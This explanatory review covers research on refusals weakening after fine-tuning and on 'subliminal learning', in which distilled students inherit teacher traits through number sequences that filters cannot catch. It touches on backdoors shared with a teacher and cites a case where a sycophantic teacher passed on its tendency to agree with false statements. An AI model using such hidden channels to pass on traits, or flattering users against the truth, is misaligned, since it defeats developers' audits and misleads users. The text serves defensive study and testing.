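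Refusals may also depend on computation at only a few token positions. In Minder's comparison, the predictions of the base and chat models differed more than three times as much over the first tokens of a reply as over the whole reply. About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's message from the model's answer. When Minder's team used the chat model's activations at those markers and the base model's everywhere else, they closed about as much of the gap between the two models' predictions as they did with the more chat-specific half of the features. Fine-tuning that changes how a student begins its replies would act on the same few positions. It is uncertain whether this is the main reason refusals weaken, because Minder's team did not fine-tune the chat model further.

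Tan and colleagues found that, across several families of language models, fine-tuned versions of a released model also inherit its vulnerabilities to harmful prompts. Itzhak's team similarly traced models' cognitive biases mainly to pretraining.

### Testing a fine-tuned model

A student may still have an ability that it never shows in ordinary tests. A developer who has tried to remove an ability can check whether it remains by briefly training a copy of the student and a model that never learned the ability on the same examples of it. If the student learns much faster, it probably still had the ability. This matters most when other people will be able to fine-tune the student, as they can once its weights are public.

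Refusals need testing again after every round of fine-tuning, including rounds on harmless data. Running the same tests on the teacher shows whether a failure is new or inherited. The teacher's results are also some guide to what the student can do, but how good a guide depends on the kind of training. Venhoff's results suggest that a base model is a better guide to a student trained by reinforcement learning than to one trained on another model's text, because the latter student may have learned kinds of reasoning its base lacked.

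Comparing features can help a developer decide what to test. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reserves part of the dictionary for features that differ between the two models. It tests this method on ten models, each fine-tuned to have a narrow behaviour, and counts a success when the method finds a feature that controls the behaviour. The method succeeded on all ten. An earlier method succeeded on six, and a crosscoder of the kind Minder's team recommended succeeded on five at its better setting. The researchers knew what each model had learned, so an auditor looking for an unknown behaviour would have a harder task.

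All such comparisons focus on what fine-tuning changed. Like Khilar's method for finding triggers, they can miss a backdoor that was already in the teacher, because both models would share the features behind it.

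## Traits that pass through a teacher's unrelated outputs

In distillation, a student learns from its teacher's outputs. The student and teacher are often versions of the same language model, so they start from the same weights. Such a student can acquire traits that its training texts never mention. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. Their paper appeared in *Nature* in 2026.

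### Numbers from a teacher with a favourite animal

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the main experiment and repeat it.

1. Give a language model a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's message) that says it loves cats. This model is the teacher.
2. Ask the teacher to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
3. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
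4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining answers, without the instruction about cats.
5. Ask this student for its favourite animal, in 50 different wordings.

The student names cats more often than it did before. Cloud's team reliably found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. In Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, they found it only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes. Nief and colleagues found it for more animals using different training settings. In one test, they trained Qwen students on 10,000 number sequences from a teacher that favored wolves, using Qwen's standard system prompt for both training and testing. The best student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model. When both stages instead used a prompt that called the model ChatGPT, the best student reached 97.9%.

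Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, tested whether training on any numbers could change a model's favourite animal. They trained control students on numbers the same model generated under a neutral prompt, and these students showed almost none of the internal shift that went with the trait. Cloud's team also shuffled a teacher's numbers across all its answers, which sharply reduced the effect in GPT-4.1 nano. In that model, the order of the numbers evidently mattered as well as how often each one occurred.

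The effect largely disappeared when Cloud's team used independently trained models as teacher and student. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) write in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that these failures and a theorem from Cloud's team suggested that the two models had to share their starting weights.

### Why shared weights should help

The theorem follows from a short calculation. Let θ be the weights that both models start from, and let the teacher's weights be θ + εΔ, where Δ is the direction in which the trait moved them and ε is a small number. Let J be the table of rates at which each output changes with each weight, for the inputs used in distillation. The two models' outputs then differ by about

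f(x; θ + εΔ) − f(x; θ) ≈ εJΔ

The student trains to reduce half the squared difference. With learning rate η, its first step changes its weights by about

ηε JᵀJΔ

where Jᵀ is J with rows and columns exchanged. The inner product of this step with Δ is

ηε Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = ηε ‖JΔ‖²

A squared length is never negative, so the step never points away from the teacher's change. The squared length is zero only if, to this approximation, the change has no effect on the outputs the student sees. This holds whether or not those outputs concern cats.

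Suppose the model has only two weights, with Δ = (1, 2), and the second weight alone controls how often the model names cats. If J = (1, 0.5), the student's step is proportional to (2, 1), so training on numbers also raises the second weight. But if J = (1, −0.25), the step is proportional to (0.5, −0.125). Its inner product with Δ is still positive, at 0.25, but the second weight decreases, which moves the student away from the trait. The theorem guarantees progress on the trait only if the teacher acquired it through a small gradient step, so that Δ is the direction in which the loss for that trait falls fastest.

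The guarantee also covers only one step. J changes during long training, and the student may fit the numbers without acquiring the trait. Language models usually train on sampled tokens rather than the teacher's full outputs, so the signal holds only on average and each example adds noise. This may partly explain why, as *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes, demonstrations usually need tens of thousands of examples.

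If the student starts from different weights, the first line of the calculation no longer holds. Most of the difference between the two models' outputs then comes from their separate histories, and the student has its own J, so its step can be at any angle to Δ.

### A digit classifier that never saw a digit

Cloud's team also demonstrated the effect in a small image network, which *Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026) examines in detail. The teacher learns to recognise handwritten digits through ten class outputs, and has a set of extra outputs that play no part in this training. The student starts from the same random weights as the teacher did and learns only to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. It can then classify digits far better than chance.

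Brockers and colleagues gave the student new random weights in one part of the network at a time. With new hidden layers, the student still learned to classify digits if it had enough extra outputs to match. It also learned, though less accurately, with a different number of layers or a convolutional design. Accuracy stayed at chance with a new class head, and the effect was very weak with a new head for the extra outputs.

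The shared heads explain this. If the extra outputs outnumber the units in the last representation, a student that matches all of them through the teacher's own head must compute nearly the same representation. The shared class head can then classify digits from it. Sharing the output heads therefore matters more than sharing weights throughout the network. Sharing all the starting weights was not sufficient, because in very wide networks the heads drifted during training and the effect collapsed.

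A language model has one output layer for everything, so these results don't apply directly to language models. Brockers and colleagues expect models of the same family to have sufficiently similar output layers, but they did not test any.

### One vector in the teacher and the student

The calculation assumes that the trait changed the teacher's weights, but a teacher with a system prompt has the same weights as its student. Blank and colleagues averaged the difference that the prompt makes to the model's activations and found that the resulting vector reproduces most of the prompt's effect. Adding a fixed vector to a layer's output is equivalent to changing that layer's biases, so a prompted teacher behaves approximately like one with altered weights.

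Students acquired almost none of the trait when the vector was removed from the teacher while it wrote its numbers. In students that acquired the trait, fine-tuning had created a similar vector, and undoing the change along that vector removed over half of the trait. For four of the 16 animals tested in Qwen, including frogs and giraffes, adding the teacher's vector to the original model never made that model name the animal, and students did not learn to prefer those animals either.

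This may also explain why transfer fails between models. A vector that represents "cats" has incidental effects on which numbers a model writes, and those effects depend on the model. Vectors from OLMo, a model from another developer, made Qwen's numbers harder for OLMo to predict. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) found further evidence that arbitrary details of the weights carry the signal. Adding random noise to the teacher's and student's weights increased transfer by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma and 1.3 in Llama.

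### The dispute over LoRA

Nief and colleagues argued in June 2026 that subliminal learning in open models is a by-product of LoRA. When they varied the rank of the LoRA correction, using Qwen's standard prompt, the wolf student's score rose from 1.0% at rank 2 to 20.8% at rank 8 and 50.4% at rank 32, then fell to 10.3% at rank 512. The preference for cats transferred best at rank 8, and the preference for eagles at rank 64. Full fine-tuning did not transfer the preferences, and Blank's team found the same.

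The effect also depended on the system prompt. These wolf students had trained with the standard prompt, which names the model as Qwen. When tested with the ChatGPT prompt instead, they mentioned wolves in 15.5% to 19.9% of answers regardless of rank, so this may be the usual rate under that prompt. Applying the LoRA correction only at the word "Qwen" in the standard prompt restored most of the effect for cats and eagles.

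Feng (2026), in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, a preliminary forum post, replied that the comparison had used one learning rate for every rank. Feng reproduced the rise and fall using a single rate. With the best rate for each rank, the preference transferred well at low ranks, but rank 256 and full fine-tuning still failed on 10,000 examples at every rate tried. With 250,000 examples, the preference transferred at every rank, and full fine-tuning approached the same level as its data grew to a million examples.

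The additional examples had to be new. Forty passes over the original 10,000 examples worked less well than two passes over 25,800. This fits the calculation, since varied examples constrain more directions of the teacher's change, but it doesn't explain why low ranks need so much less data.

Tang and colleagues have since obtained transfer with full fine-tuning in a small model, so LoRA is not required. They used plain gradient descent, without the separate step size per weight that Blank's team had thought necessary. LoRA does make the effect appear with far less data, which matters to the many developers who fine-tune on a few thousand examples. Feng's experiments do not contradict the separate finding that the effect depends on the prompt.

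### Transfer between different models

In October 2026, Tang and colleagues tested which shared properties matter. They used Pythia models with 160 million weights and OLMo models with a billion, so they could vary the random starting weights, the pretraining texts and the order of those texts. They fine-tuned each teacher to prefer an animal, had it write numbers, and trained students on those numbers. Control students trained on numbers from the unaltered model.

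They repeated this with many training settings and counted a student as successful if it was more likely to name the animal than every control was. The table shows gains for successful students only, in percentage points over the matched control.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Same random start, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
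| Different random start, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| OLMo: same model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| Same random start, different texts | 37% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
| Different random start, same texts | 48% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| Both different | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

Chance doesn't explain the small percentages. Among Pythia pairs that differed in both respects, 5,010 students beat every control, while random relabelling of the runs rarely gave more than 586. Transfer therefore does not require shared weights, but it is much weaker without them, and most students of a different model did not stand out from the controls. The strongest results between Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability, though the OLMo students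 showed little such damage.

"Shared starting weights" can mean the same weights at the start of distillation or the same random weights before pretraining. The theorem concerns the first, which only the same-model pairs have. Models that share a random start but pretrain on different data have different weights by the time distillation begins. A shared random start still helped considerably in Pythia, but it made no clear difference in OLMo when the texts differed.

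Some of the signal in Pythia came from simple number frequencies. Tang and colleagues generated artificial sequences by drawing each number independently, matching only how often the teacher began its answers with that number. Training on these sequences preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer between copies of the same Pythia model, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. The larger instruction-tuned models in earlier shuffling tests seem to depend more on order, so it is uncertain how far the Pythia results apply to them.

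Tang and colleagues also tried a form of distillation in which the student continues ordinary text and learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In 13 of the 30, the student picked up more of the preference than it did from a teacher built on its own base model. Shared weights seem to matter little here, but the outputs are less unrelated to the preference than they appear, because the teacher's probabilities include one for "bear" even when no text mentions an animal. When the researchers removed 43 animal names from a version of the training that used only the teacher's top-ranked tokens, transfer fell sharply, and almost none remained between two Pythia models of different sizes.

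A failure to pass a trait between models is also hard to interpret, because transmitting a trait and acquiring one are separate abilities. A student that learns nothing from one teacher may still learn from another. In the experiments with probabilities, Pythia teachers from early in pretraining passed the preference to later students, but early students acquired almost nothing from later teachers.

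For number sequences, then, sharing weights at the start of distillation helps a great deal but isn't necessary. Traits may pass between models more easily through ordinary text. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work in which traits passed between models when the prompts covered a broad range of subjects. Such text can contain meaning that a filter missed. By contrast, distilling predictions about cities did not give Yang and Park's weaker networks a better map.

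### Traits related to the teacher's

A student may also acquire a trait its teacher was never given. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, published in October, gave teachers one of 30 favourite colours, cities or animals, then measured how training on their outputs changed the student's probability for all 30. For a teacher with trait *z* and a possible answer *z′*, the score is the average over ten questions of

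log (probability of *z′* after training / probability of *z′* before training)

A teacher told to prefer emerald, for example, raised its student's preference for "green" more than for "emerald". Across 30 combinations of model, trait category, type of output and training method, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own in 678 of 900 cases. The teacher's trait came first in the other 25%. Because each trait had 29 competitors, it would have come first in only about 3% of cases if the outputs carried no specific information.

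Related answers also gained. In all 30 combinations, traits in the teacher's group, such as colours of similar hue or cities in the same region, gained more on average than traits in other groups, after adjusting for teachers and answers with generally high scores. One would expect this if the student learns a direction in its activations that several related concepts share. All these teachers and students came from the same model, so the study does not establish whether related traits also spread between different models.

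### What a filter can remove

Removing outputs that mention a trait or plainly stand for it may not stop a student from inheriting it. In *Subliminal Corruption*, Vir and Bhatnagar (2025) trained GPT-2 students on number sequences from a teacher that tended to agree with users' false statements. They followed Cloud's team in discarding sequences that contained numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666 and 911, but the students still became more inclined to agree with false statements. The size of the effect is uncertain because the study scored answers by textual similarity.

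After filtering, the teacher's outputs still differ from an unbiased model's in how often ordinary sequences occur. An unbiased model could have written any one of these sequences, so inspecting them individually, by hand or with another model, gives no reason to reject them. Filtering the text does even less when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities, because the text doesn't contain the signal.

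A more precise filter would target the few positions where the trait changes the output. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found that five tokens carried about 70% of the measured difference between biased and neutral prompts in an average sequence. It also cites experiments in which excluding such tokens from training weakened transfer. But finding these tokens requires comparing teachers with different biases, so the developer needs some idea of the trait. *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* describes the same limitation in another prevention method.

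Hadley and Gultepe suggest examining gradients instead of text, because gradients from a steered teacher's data correlate with the steering vector. This could reveal a signal no reader would notice, although an auditor would probably still need candidate vectors to compare them with.

Starting the student from a different base model reduces the risk from number-like data, but the developer loses whatever they wanted from the original base. A developer who keeps the same base has to test the finished student against a control trained on outputs from an unaltered teacher. Nief's results suggest testing with the system prompt used in training, and Zhao and Zhong's suggest asking about related traits as well as the suspected one. The developer should also check the student's probabilities where possible. In one of Feng's runs, the probability of "cat" rose from the start of training, but the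 student almost never gave it as an answer for the first thousand steps.
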